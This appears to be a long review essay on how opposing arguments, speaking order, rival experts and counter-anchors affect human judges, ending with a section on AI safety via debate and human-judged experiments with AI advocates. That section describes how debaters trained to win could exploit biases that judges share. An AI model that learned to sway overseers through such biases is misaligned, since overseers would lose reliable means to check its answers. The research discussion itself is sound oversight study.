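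On a more hopeful reading, people learn from hearing both frames which of their values each answer would serve. Someone who has never thought about permits for rallies, for example, may not notice on her own that free speech is at stake. Her verdict after hearing both frames could fit her values better than if she had heard neither. To check this, a researcher would have to compare people who heard both frames with people who heard none, as well as with people who heard one.

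Sniderman and Theriault also presented the two frames unusually fairly. They wrote both frames, kept them short and put them next to each other in the question. Neither frame included a rebuttal of the other, and nobody with an interest in the result chose the wording.

### Replies to gains and losses

*Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) tested how opposing frames and group discussion affect responses to valence framing, using the disease problem and similar problems on other subjects. Some participants answered after reading one version, as in the original experiments. Others also read the opposite version before answering, and others discussed the problem in small groups. In some groups everyone had read the same version, and in others the members had read different ones.

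The usual framing effect appeared among people who read only one version. It largely disappeared among people who also read the opposite version or talked with people who had read a different one. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced the effect less reliably. Expertise also helped, but not always. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study still showed framing effects, though they included self-described experts on framing.

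After the reply, people who had started from opposite wordings mostly no longer gave different answers. This partly resolves the doubt about whether judges who see both wordings simply stick to their first answer, because the two groups would have continued to differ if that were common.

Druckman and Nelson (2003) found the same pattern for emphasis framing in *Framing and Deliberation*. Their participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The framing effect persisted when participants discussed the issue with people who had read the same article, but disappeared when the discussion included people who had read the other one. So discussion helps when it exposes people to the other view. This may be why it made no difference in Troop and Lagnado's experiment with the shipwrecked sailors, where every member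 of a group had read the same case.

The members of a jury or panel therefore shouldn't all get their information from the same speaker. This doesn't mean the panel can replace an opposing speaker, though. Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups worked because the researchers had made sure that someone in each group had read the other side.

### Strong frames against weak ones

In all these experiments, the opposing frames were about equally good. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied what happens when one frame is better than the other. They tested adults and students on two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally.

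They first had other people rate how effective various arguments were. Otherwise, "strong" could just mean "changed people's minds", and the claim that strong frames win would be true by definition. On urban growth, the raters considered preserving open space an effective argument for the proposal and higher housing costs an effective argument against it. They gave lower ratings to the claims that it would build better communities and that ordinary voters weren't competent to decide such questions. On the rally, they rated both free speech and public safety as strong arguments.

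Chong and Druckman then gave people different combinations of these arguments. When people read one argument alone, the strong ones shifted opinion and the weak ones had little effect. When two strong arguments opposed each other, opinion ended up in between, as Sniderman and Theriault would expect. When a strong argument opposed a weak one, the strong one prevailed.

The number of frames mattered much less than their quality. Reading the same frame again added little, and a side with more frames did not win if its frames were worse. This is hard to reconcile with any model that adds up the effects of each frame. If a strong frame were worth 0.40 standard deviations and a weak one 0.05, adding the effects would mean that nine weak frames beat a strong one and that three cut its advantage by more than a third. Chong and Druckman's participants seem instead to have compared the arguments and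 sided with the one that looked better.

Sometimes a weak frame even left people further from its position than if they had never read it. This makes sense if readers assume that an advocate leads with his best argument. A defender who argues only that voters are too ignorant to decide seems to have nothing better. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical judge draws the same inference from silence. The inference was wrong in this experiment, because the researchers had handed out a weak argument although a strong one existed, but the participants had no way to know that.

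Chong and Druckman explain these results with a theory in which a consideration affects a person's opinion only if she already understands it and it comes to mind. If she thinks about it deliberately, it must also seem relevant and weighty enough to count. A single frame can succeed just by bringing a consideration to mind. People who see two opposing frames are more likely to compare them, and a weak frame fails when they do. Knowledgeable people did more of this comparing and were less influenced by repetition.

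The theory implies that equal speaking time does not reliably make a contest fair. If only one side has a strong frame available, more speeches from the other side will not close the gap, and a bad argument from that side may widen it. On a moral question this could be proper, because a side with nothing good to say ought to lose, but that depends on what makes a frame strong.

### When the reply comes later

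Participants in these experiments read the opposing frames close together. Public arguments about abortion or the treatment of animals last for years, and people may hear the two sides weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) had people read competing messages days or weeks apart on topics such as the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001. Messages that would have offset each other if read together no longer did. Most people's opinions followed the most recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

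People who formed a definite opinion as they read were exceptions. They tended to keep that opinion and gave the earlier message more weight than the later one. So the delay that makes the later message more persuasive to casual readers can make it less persuasive to engaged ones.

Chong and Druckman (2013) studied this from the replying side's point of view in *Counterframing Effects*. In an experiment that ran over several sessions, they varied when and how often people met a counterframe. Its effect depended on how strongly people held the opinion they had formed from the first frame. When those opinions were weak, delaying the reply did little to reduce its effect and could even increase it, since the first frame was wearing off and the counterframe was fresh. A delayed reply worked poorly on people who had formed strong opinions in the meantime, for example because they had met the first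 frame repeatedly.

An opponent usually can't tell whether a judge is attentive. If he replies at once, he gives up the chance to have the last word with inattentive judges, but he avoids losing the attentive ones altogether. Attentive judges are probably more common in moral disputes, because people tend to feel more strongly about right and wrong than about issues like zoning.

A delay between frames favors the first one when people choose what they read in the meantime. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012), Druckman, Fein and Leeper ran an experiment on health care policy over several sessions and let some participants choose their own information between frames. These participants held on to the first frame and rejected later ones, as strongly as when researchers repeated the first frame several times. Presumably they had looked for articles that agreed with the view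 they had just formed, which strengthened the first frame's influence.

Courts and organised debates avoid most of this problem by keeping the judge in the room until she has heard the reply. This may matter more in a trial than giving each side the same number of speeches, and it is easy to do.

### Pooling the experiments

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Across all contexts, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behavior. In the more realistic studies in which frames competed, the effects were small.

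If these labels follow the usual conventions, *d* is about 0.5 without competition and about 0.2 with it, so competition seems to remove much but not all of a frame's influence.

Comparing single-frame studies with competing-frame studies gives only a rough estimate of how much an opposing frame reduces the framing effect. The studies with competing frames may also have used more familiar issues, more representative participants or more measured language, any of which could have reduced the effect on its own. Only experiments that randomly assign people to hear one frame or both, as Druckman's did, can isolate the effect of the opposing frame.

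An average also hides the distinction Chong and Druckman found most important, between strong and weak frames. Suppose half of the competitive experiments matched two equally strong frames, which cancelled out, and the other half matched a strong frame with a weak one and found an effect of 0.40. The average would be 0.20, a small effect that no single experiment found. An advocate would learn little from it about how he would fare against a particular opponent.

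Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens appear to be more competent than some scholars have supposed. Their figures fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because two frames can cancel out on average while still swaying individual judges. Other measurements could test competence, such as whether judges who heard both sides follow their own values, or whether they respond differently to good and bad reasons.

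The negligible effect on behaviour is hard to apply to moral judges. A questionnaire answer about whether an act was wrong expresses an attitude, but a juror's vote has consequences, so it is partly behaviour and may not shift as easily as a rating on a seven-point scale.

### What makes a frame strong

Chong and Druckman's raters said which arguments they found effective, and the experiments confirmed that other people found them effective too. Neither step shows that the arguments were good. In *Framing Theory*, a review published the same year, Chong and Druckman warn against confusing effectiveness with quality. Strong frames can rest on exaggeration or lies and play on people's fears and prejudices.

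Some researchers have studied what makes a frame strong. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave people identical frames from sources of different credibility. An argument about aid to the poor influenced people when it came from Colin Powell, the former general, but not when it came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. An article about a Klan rally likewise influenced people when it seemed to come from the *New York Times* but not the *National Enquirer*. It is sensible to trust a reliable source on whether a claim is true, but less sensible to trust one on how much free speech matters compared with public order. Powell's military career, for example, gave him no special knowledge of how to weigh such values.

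Arceneaux (2012), in *Cognitive Biases and the Strength of Political Arguments*, found in two experiments that arguments which made people afraid of losing something were more persuasive, even when a counterargument accompanied them. The counterargument did not remove the advantage because the bias had affected how strong each argument seemed. If this holds generally, the side that can describe its opponent's proposal as a loss starts with an advantage, and that will often be the side defending the status quo.

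*Investigating Frame Strength* (Aarøe, 2011) compared frames built around a particular person's situation with frames built around the wider issue, using a disputed Danish immigration rule. The personal frame was stronger among people who reacted with intense emotion, and the general frame was stronger among those who felt little emotion.

A frame's effect also depends on what the judge already values. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, found that conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument appealed to patriotism and loyalty, and that liberals were more receptive to military spending when it appealed to fairness. People asked to write something that would persuade the other camp mostly appealed to their own camp's values. So a sincere advocate will often unknowingly choose a weaker frame than a cynical one who studies his audience.

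Adapting an argument to its audience isn't necessarily manipulation. If same-sex marriage really does serve a value that conservatives hold, telling them so gives them a relevant reason to support it. But an advocate can make the argument without believing it, and his ability to find such an argument depends more on his skill than on the merits of his position.

An experimenter could separate perceived strength from merit by setting two kinds of argument against each other. The first kind would be rated as effective but have a flaw that is obvious once someone points it out, and the second would be sound but seem dull. If the flawed arguments still win after an opponent has exposed the flaw, competition selects for something other than good reasons. Most studies so far place an opposing consideration next to the first one and leave the judge to compare them, which is a much weaker reply than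 a rebuttal.

### Moral verdicts

Some of the political issues in these experiments are also moral ones. Whether racists have a right to march is a question of what people owe each other, and participants in the experiments by Nelson and his colleagues, and by Sniderman and Theriault, had to weigh two values that most of them held. The main finding is that judges lean towards a value when they hear it stressed, and move back when they hear the other stressed too. I see no reason to expect this to fail in moral disputes, many of which also involve a conflict between two widely held values.

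However, people can return to their prior values only if they have ranked them, and Sartre's student has not. Hearing both frames would leave him as undecided as he was at the start, and he could end up choosing because of something neither advocate said. Many judges are probably in his position when they face unfamiliar moral questions.

People also treat some moral considerations as limits instead of weighing them against others. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is never permissible won't accept it to save five lives, so an advocate's vivid description of the five should hardly move her. But if the advocate persuades her that the act is something other than killing, such as letting a person die, her verdict could change completely. Experiments on policy questions like urban growth can't show how common such all-or-nothing changes are, because those questions are mostly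 matters of degree.

The death penalty is perhaps the best test case because opinions about it are moral, strong and long-standing. *Persuasion and Resistance* (Peffley and Hurwitz, 2007) reports a national survey that presented Americans with arguments against it. Black respondents were more responsive than white respondents, both to the argument that the penalty is unfair because most of the people executed are black and to the argument that too many innocent people are being executed. White respondents who heard the racial argument became more supportive of the death penalty. *Revisiting White Backlash* (Butler, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018) did not find this backlash, which fits Guess and Coppock's results. It is therefore more believable that white respondents resisted the racial argument than that it increased their support for the death penalty.

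A supporter of the death penalty who believes that murderers deserve to die can accept the argument about innocent people and turn against the penalty without giving up that belief or admitting that she was wrong to hold it. To accept the argument that nobody deserves to die, she would have to do both. An advocate replying to a claim about desert may therefore achieve more by changing the subject than by contradicting the claim, and could use the same approach in other debates. But this leaves the claim unanswered, and a judge who hears only that kind of reply never finds out whether it was true.

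## Simulated trials: speaking order, opposing experts and counter-proposals

A mock trial is closer to a moral dispute than most counterframing experiments, which ask about policy. One advocate accuses a person, another defends him, and a judge decides whether he is to blame. The researcher controls what each advocate says and when, so she can give every judge the same facts and change only who presents them or in what order.

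### Two partisan speakers or one neutral speaker

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind (1972) asked whether judges who expect to find a defendant guilty resist that expectation better when two opposed advocates present the case. In their test case, a defendant had used force against someone who assaulted him in a tavern, and student judges decided whether this was lawful self-defence. According to the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the researchers wrote fifty brief statements of fact, half of which tended to justify the defendant and half to condemn him.

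*Procedural Justice*, a 1977 book review by Diamond and Zeisel, describes how the researchers led half of the judges to expect guilt by reading out a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly turned out to be unlawful. Some judges then heard all fifty facts from one person. Others heard the damaging facts from a student at a table marked "prosecution" and the favourable ones from a student at a table marked "defense".

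Among judges with no prior expectation, the number of speakers made no detectable difference. Among those who expected guilt, more found the defendant guilty after hearing one neutral speaker than after hearing two partisan ones. Everyone received the same fifty facts, so the difference must come from how the judges regarded the speakers.

The gap was widest halfway through, when the judges had heard only the facts against the defendant. Nobody had yet replied to the prosecutor, so a reply can't be what protected the judges who were listening to him. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what they hear from a speaker they know to be partisan, and more readily believe one who seems balanced. Milgrom and Roberts's theory requires this scepticism, but Esponda and Vespa found almost none of it in their laboratory. Perhaps people are sceptical when a sign on the table reminds them that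 the speaker is partisan. If so, part of the benefit of an adversarial debate comes simply from telling the judge which side each speaker is on.

Damaska accepts the findings but denies that they show Anglo-American trials are superior to continental European ones. In a continental trial the judge questions the witnesses herself, while all the judges in the experiment only listened. They also had to take the fifty facts as true, so the exercise resembled closing speeches more than the hearing of evidence. Diamond and Zeisel add that the two systems differ much less in practice than in the experiment, and that college students may not react as other adults do.

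Damaska's point about agreed facts makes the experiment more relevant to moral arguments, in which the two sides often accept what happened and disagree about whether it was justified. His other objections are harder to dismiss. Nobody had an independent standard for the right verdict, so the judges who followed their expectation may have been the ones who were right. The facts were also split exactly evenly, so in his view the judges needed some push to reach a verdict at all. He thinks the difference between the two formats might have disappeared if the judges had needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

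Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, also studied lopsided cases, but from the advocates' side. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man stabs a friend with a piece of glass after the friend has knocked him down. The students spent points to buy facts and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Some had a financial stake in winning for their client, and others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision.

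When only a quarter of the available facts favoured their side, the partisan lawyers bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the others. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that advocates with a stake in the result search harder. But the partisans passed along almost nothing that hurt their client, while the others passed along roughly the mix of facts they had found.

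Their averages allow a rough estimate of what a judge would hear from two partisans. The lawyer with the weak case bought 27.5 facts when facing another partisan, of which about seven would have been favourable. The lawyer with the strong case bought 17, of which about 13 would have been favourable. If each presented only the favourable facts, 35% of what the judge heard would support the weak side, instead of the true 25%. So two partisans can make a lopsided dispute look closer than it is, which doesn't happen in Froeb and Kobayashi's model. The lawyers may not notice this, since *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role distorts how people interpret the evidence in their own case.

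### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order can favour the first speaker, which psychologists call a primacy effect, or the last speaker, which they call a recency effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale reviewed the early evidence in 1957 and found some studies with primacy effects, some with recency effects and some with neither.

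Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) showed that timing could explain part of this. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer into one block of the plaintiff's material and one of the defendant's. Participants took in the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their verdict either immediately or a week later. The last speaker gained when a week separated the blocks and the verdict followed immediately. The first speaker gained when the blocks came back to back and the verdict came a week later. Neither speaker gained clearly when there was no delay or when there were both delays.

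Forgetting can produce this pattern, because people forget most of what they hear quickly and the rest slowly. Suppose a speech has a strength of 10 when the judge has just heard it. Suppose also that the first speech lasts slightly better because it forms her first picture of the case, so it drops to 5 after one week and 4 after two, while the second drops to 4 after one week. These figures are invented, but they give the right result in all four conditions.

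| Between speeches | Before verdict | First speech | Second speech | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | No delay | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| No delay | One week | 5 | 4 | First speaker |
| One week | No delay | 5 | 10 | Last speaker |
| One week | One week | 4 | 4 | Neither |

Most experiments on the order of evidence have found a recency effect, although according to the table order should hardly matter in most mock trials, because they have no long delays. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reviews this research. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) found that the later side gained in three of their four conditions. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence was most likely to influence mock jurors when it came late in the trial. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found a recency effect whenever participants had to estimate the probability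 of guilt after each piece of evidence. When participants gave only one estimate, at the end, late evidence gained only if they had also received background information.

Some of the exceptions come from experiments that imitate a trial more closely. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier research ignored how courts proceed. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found a primacy effect. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, had already warned lawyers that primacy occurs only under certain conditions.

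An advocate may be able to gain an advantage, whether he speaks first or second, by addressing the other side's evidence. In an older experiment described by Engel and colleagues, Insko (1962) gave mock jurors statements that either argued one side only or also discussed and dismissed the other side's evidence. The second speaker gained when he addressed the other side's evidence and the first speaker had not. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, the first speaker gained if he addressed the other side's evidence and the second did not.

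### Giving the defence the last word

Engel, Timme and Glöckner ran the experiments in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (2020) because legal systems disagree about who should speak last. In American federal courts, the prosecution speaks, the defence responds and the prosecution rebuts, while German law guarantees the defendant the last word.

Participants acted as jurors in the case of Hans H., whose employer accused him of stealing money from the company safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness placed him at the scene, and someone had seen a car there of the same uncommon type as the one he drove. In his favour, a witness had seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in the time. In the first study, with 221 people, some read all the incriminating facts before the exculpating ones, while others read a sequence that largely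 alternated between the two.

In Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), 32% of participants convicted Hans when the exculpating facts came last, compared with 40% after the balanced sequence. With roughly 110 people reading each sequence, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from a second study of 332 people, which also found a recency effect.

Engel and colleagues conclude that the defendant should have the last word if the law wants to prevent false convictions. But by their calculation, the evidence in the version of the case they chose made the defendant, Hans, more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. If that figure is right, giving him the last word moved jurors further from the correct verdict. The calculation takes each piece of evidence more or less at face value, and a juror may reasonably trust a confident eyewitness less than that.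 Still, their recommendation rests on the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. People who disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals don't agree on which mistake would be worse, so this reasoning can't determine who should speak last in those debates.

On this evidence, debate organisers who ask judges for a provisional verdict are more likely to help the last speaker than to commit judges to the first. Engel and colleagues asked some participants, after half of the evidence, which way they were leaning. The researchers expected this to commit people to their first impression and strengthen any primacy effect, but it didn't. When Kerstholt and Jackson asked participants for repeated estimates, the estimates favoured late evidence. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, by Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, uses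 the term evaluation bias for a change in judgment caused by having to state one along the way.

### Evidence in story order

Order also matters within a single side's case. Nancy Pennington (not the Pennington of the 1982 experiment) and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened, rather than adding up the pieces, and then look for the verdict that fits the story best. Jurors trust a story more when it covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

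Pennington and Hastie (1988) tested how the order of evidence affects verdicts, using evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence was presented either in story order, which follows the sequence of events, or in witness order, which groups the evidence by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of participants found the defendant guilty of murder, compared with 31% when only the defence's evidence was. The figure was 59% when both sides' evidence was in story order and 63% when both were in witness order.

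This looks like a large effect that an opponent can cancel by telling his own story, if he has one. A defence lawyer who argues only that the evidence falls short has no sequence of events to offer, however he arranges his presentation. In a moral dispute, the accuser can usually narrate the act and its consequences, while a defender who relies on a principle, or on harms the act prevented, has much less to narrate.

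A story also changes how jurors see the evidence. Engel and colleagues describe research in which people who were moving towards a verdict came to overrate the facts that supported it and underrate the rest. In principle, this could help the first speaker, because jurors who settle on a story early may bend later evidence to fit it, or the last speaker, because jurors who are still undecided may settle on the story they heard most recently.

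### Changing the order instead of arguing

An advocate can't rebut the advantage of speaking last as he could a fact or a frame, because replying to the last speaker makes him the last speaker. A final speech can be useful even when the judge is perfectly rational. In *The order of presentation in trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2022) model litigants who share the same witnesses, none of whom can lie, and find that a litigant may prefer to present second but never prefers to present first.

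Whoever runs the proceedings can reduce the effect by shortening the turns, so that the two sides alternate and neither has a long uninterrupted turn at the end. The balanced sequence in the Hans H. experiment did this, although it also finished with a fact in his favour. But if Pennington and Hastie are right, alternation makes each case harder to follow as a story, because the advocate has to tell it in fragments.

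The legal scholar Emily Spottswood worries more about primacy. She proposes that a neutral person write a single opening statement and decide the order of the witnesses, unless the parties agree otherwise. This would also prevent either side from choosing the first description of the act. But Thibaut, Walker and Lind's judges were less guarded with a neutral speaker than with partisan ones, so any slant in a neutral opening statement could do more harm than the same slant in a lawyer's speech.

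Bruine de Bruin (2005) notes in *Save the last dance for me* that in contests where juries score performers one after another, drawing lots for the order does not reduce the order effect. A debate with several judges can do better by having half of them hear the accuser first and half the defender first. Each judge may still be biased, but the biases will tend to offset each other when the judges vote.

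A pause before the verdict could reduce the last speaker's advantage. Miller and Campbell's results suggest that the pause has to match the gap between the speeches, because a week's wait after two consecutive speeches helped the first speaker. Nobody knows the right length for an ordinary debate. Other researchers found recency effects without any delay, so the pattern in the table does not always hold.

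### Experts who contradict each other

Replying to an expert is a good test of whether an opponent can correct a judge, because an experimenter can control whether the expert's research is sound or flawed. Levett recounts in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that the American Supreme Court, in its 1993 *Daubert* ruling, assumed that opposing experts protect juries from junk science. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* points out that this safeguard works only if lawyers recognise that the research is unreliable and know to call someone who will challenge it.

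Levett and Kovera (2008) tested how an opposing expert affects mock jurors. The jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some transcripts had no opposing expert, some included standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some included a prosecution expert who criticised the defence expert's methods.

Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but did not help them tell good research from bad. Jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert testified, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid and whether or not the prosecution expert had criticised its methods. Levett later ran three studies of why opposing experts fail as a safeguard.

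In a more encouraging experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison in a sexual assault case. More of them voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the testimony's limits, and instructions from the judge had no effect. But jurors would also have acquitted more often if they had become suspicious of all experts. To rule that out, the experimenters would have had to show that the defence expert's criticism did less damage to valid testimony.

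Two debaters who accuse each other of bad reasoning could similarly leave the judge trusting neither, so that the better argument loses its advantage. Moral arguments might do better than expert testimony because jurors can't check a laboratory method, whereas a judge can reread an argument and see whether its conclusion follows once an opponent has pointed to a gap. A claim about what most people's intuitions are, or about how much an animal suffers, would be harder to check, like the hair comparison.

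### Answering a number with a number

Sometimes the judge has to decide on an amount as well as a verdict. People who hear a figure before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a civil trial, the lawyer for an injured patient can use this effect by asking for a large sum. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) explains that defence lawyers often leave such a demand unanswered because naming a lower sum might sound like an admission that the client owes something.

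In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, mock jurors saw a shortened medical malpractice trial in one of six versions. The patient's lawyer asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain and suffering. The defendant's lawyer ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or said that if the jurors awarded any damages, the sum should be only $50,000. The higher demand greatly increased awards and only slightly reduced the chance that jurors would hold the defendant liable. Naming a counter-figure did not make jurors more likely to hold the defendant liable, so Campbell and colleagues think lawyers are mistaken to fear that it will.

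ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, reports that the counter-figure lowered the overall award by 43% compared with ignoring the demand and by 76% compared with attacking it. These percentages imply that jurors awarded more than twice as much when the defence attacked the demand as when it ignored it. An attack may keep the demand in jurors' minds without giving them another number to move towards, but an effect that large needs replication. The paper also cites a 2002 study in which a defence figure lowered awards and a 2006 study in which it had no effect.

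Legal training does not seem to stop sentencing demands from influencing people's decisions. In a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, both the prosecution's and the defence's demands influenced the students' decisions.

Counter-figures are probably the clearest case in these trials of an opponent answering a biasing influence with another of the same kind. A counter-figure may still not bring the award any closer to what the injury deserves, because $50,000 is as arbitrary as $5 million. If jurors settle somewhere between the two figures, each lawyer gains by naming a more extreme one, and the small risk of losing on liability gives the patient's lawyer little reason for restraint. An experimenter could vary the severity of the injury to see whether awards follow it more closely when jurors hear two figures instead of one. The same problem would arise in a moral dispute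 over how long a punishment should last or how much a government owes the victims of an old injustice.

### Juries and longer cases

Real jurors discuss the case with each other, but the participants in most of these experiments did not. Campbell and colleagues used a computer simulation to turn individual answers into jury verdicts. Discussion does not necessarily weaken an order effect. Some American states let jurors discuss a case before the trial ends. Researchers who studied this practice, quoted in an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra, found that evidence presented after the early discussion had relatively more influence on the verdict than evidence presented before it.

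Juries can also enlarge a small effect by following the majority, and studies of jury deliberation have consistently found that the initial split of opinion affects the verdict. Suppose that twelve jurors form their first opinions independently, each with the 40% chance of favouring conviction that Engel and colleagues found with the balanced sequence. About 16% of such juries would start with a majority for conviction. If that chance were 32%, the rate when the defence evidence came last, only about 5% would.

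Engel and colleagues acknowledge that in a real trial, days of conflicting testimony could instead neutralise an order effect in the closing speeches. Their participants read a dozen short items once, on a screen, and could not go back to them. A debate judge with a transcript would be better placed to resist the effect than either these participants or a real trial's judge or jury, since she could reread the first speech after hearing the last.

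Jurors also receive instructions that moral judges lack. Hans H.'s jurors had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, and the tavern judges had a legal test of how much force a person may use. A moral judge usually has no agreed test and no rule about which side wins if she remains unsure, so she may depend more than a juror on the order of the speeches or on which story is better. But she might have firmer views about right and wrong than about a theft from a company safe, in which case the speakers would influence her less. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same speeches about the tavern fight. One group would get the legal test and the other only the question "Was this wrong?", and half of each group would hear the speeches in reverse order.

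## Experiments with AI systems as advocates before human judges

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for opposite answers to a question while a person decides which one won. They wanted a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so a system that learns to win will learn to be honest. They had tried the idea only on images of handwritten digits, and they wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges would take significant research.

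Training an AI advocate to win makes a judge's biases more dangerous than they are in court. A lawyer may never notice that a certain phrase sways juries, but training rewards whatever wins, even if nobody understands why.

### Errors that judges share

Asking more judges helps a developer when the judges' mistakes are random, but not when most people make the same mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute, treats such shared mistakes as a weak point of debate and suggests a partial fix.

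In the theory behind debate, developers would ideally answer a hard question with a huge calculation that consults people on many small questions. Nobody could run it in full, so debate is a shortcut in which people check only a few of the steps. But if people consistently get some kinds of step wrong, the full calculation may give the wrong answer, and a debate that accurately reproduces its result will give the same wrong answer.

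Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may change people's answers however he likes on up to that share of questions. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on a few answers that might be mistaken. An argument that rests entirely on people's verdict about pushing a man off a footbridge would probably fail, because Bob would change that verdict.

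It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often judges are wrong. Suppose judges are wrong on only 1% of the moral questions people normally meet, namely those involving a single identified victim. Debaters who knew this could turn every dispute into a question about a single victim, and the judges would then nearly always be wrong, even though the 1% figure was accurate. Irving recognizes this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

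Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how to measure the share of errors on questions without known answers. UK AISI replied that larger and more expert teams can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, and that developers could otherwise raise the assumed share until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. For moral questions, framing experiments can set a minimum for the share of errors, but Irving's scheme needs a maximum.

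### One adviser or two debaters

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps judges who hold opposed beliefs. They chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

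Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The advocates could cite sources, and the judges could ask them questions before judging the claim again.

| Judges | Correct before and after two debaters | Correct before and after one adviser |
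|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Sceptics gained as much from the debates as mainstream judges did, but they also improved with a single adviser. The 4.7-point gap between their final scores in the two formats could be due to chance. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the sceptics' improvement, which was actually seven points.

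The sceptics also started only two to four points behind the mainstream judges in accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 hardly affected their answers to these particular claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a prior belief than its design suggests.

In the sessions with one adviser, 75% of judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the adviser contradicted them, while 51% of judges who started out right gave up the correct answer. The true side therefore had an advantage even when the adviser had no opponent. This makes argument what Scott Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for the side that is right. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so the adviser's contradictions led to 71 correct answers being lost and only 62 gained.

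A single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, and much of the ten-point difference between the formats comes from mainstream judges whom the adviser misled. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of their debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific topics, such as mirror-image versions of biological molecules, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each of the 507 judges took part in only one session. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a session with a single adviser.

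Part of the 16-point gain may come from an unlucky start, because the judges in the debate condition did worse than chance before hearing anything. If the debate had only prompted them to guess again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. In a version where the final question concerned a related claim, the judges' accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could be due to chance. Debate probably helps judges on such questions, but by less than 16 points.

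Some judges also discussed the claim in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Unlike the people in Druckman and Nelson's discussions, these judges had already read both sides.

### Why moral questions might be different

The researchers could score the judges because they knew the answers to the questions. Carro and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, noting that topics on which people hold strong beliefs often lack an objective answer, and that a change of belief there would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. If the views of opponents and supporters of the death penalty moved closer together after a debate, they might have learned something, or the debaters might have worn them down.

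Rahman and colleagues also found that citing conflicting evidence was by far the most common way their advocates tried to persuade, while stories and appeals to empathy were rare. Their debates therefore contained little of the vivid presentation that might mislead someone judging a moral argument. If both sides agree on the facts of a moral case, advocates may have no journal articles to cite and may rely more on presentation.

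The better moral case might also lack the advantage that true claims had. A study that contradicts a judge's belief gives her a clear reason to change her mind, but an advocate who praises fairness gives her no comparable reason to stop ranking loyalty above it. However, many moral disputes depend partly on facts, such as whether executions deter murder, and a debate between AI systems may help with those facts as much as it did with COVID-19.

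### Rhetorical tricks inside a debate

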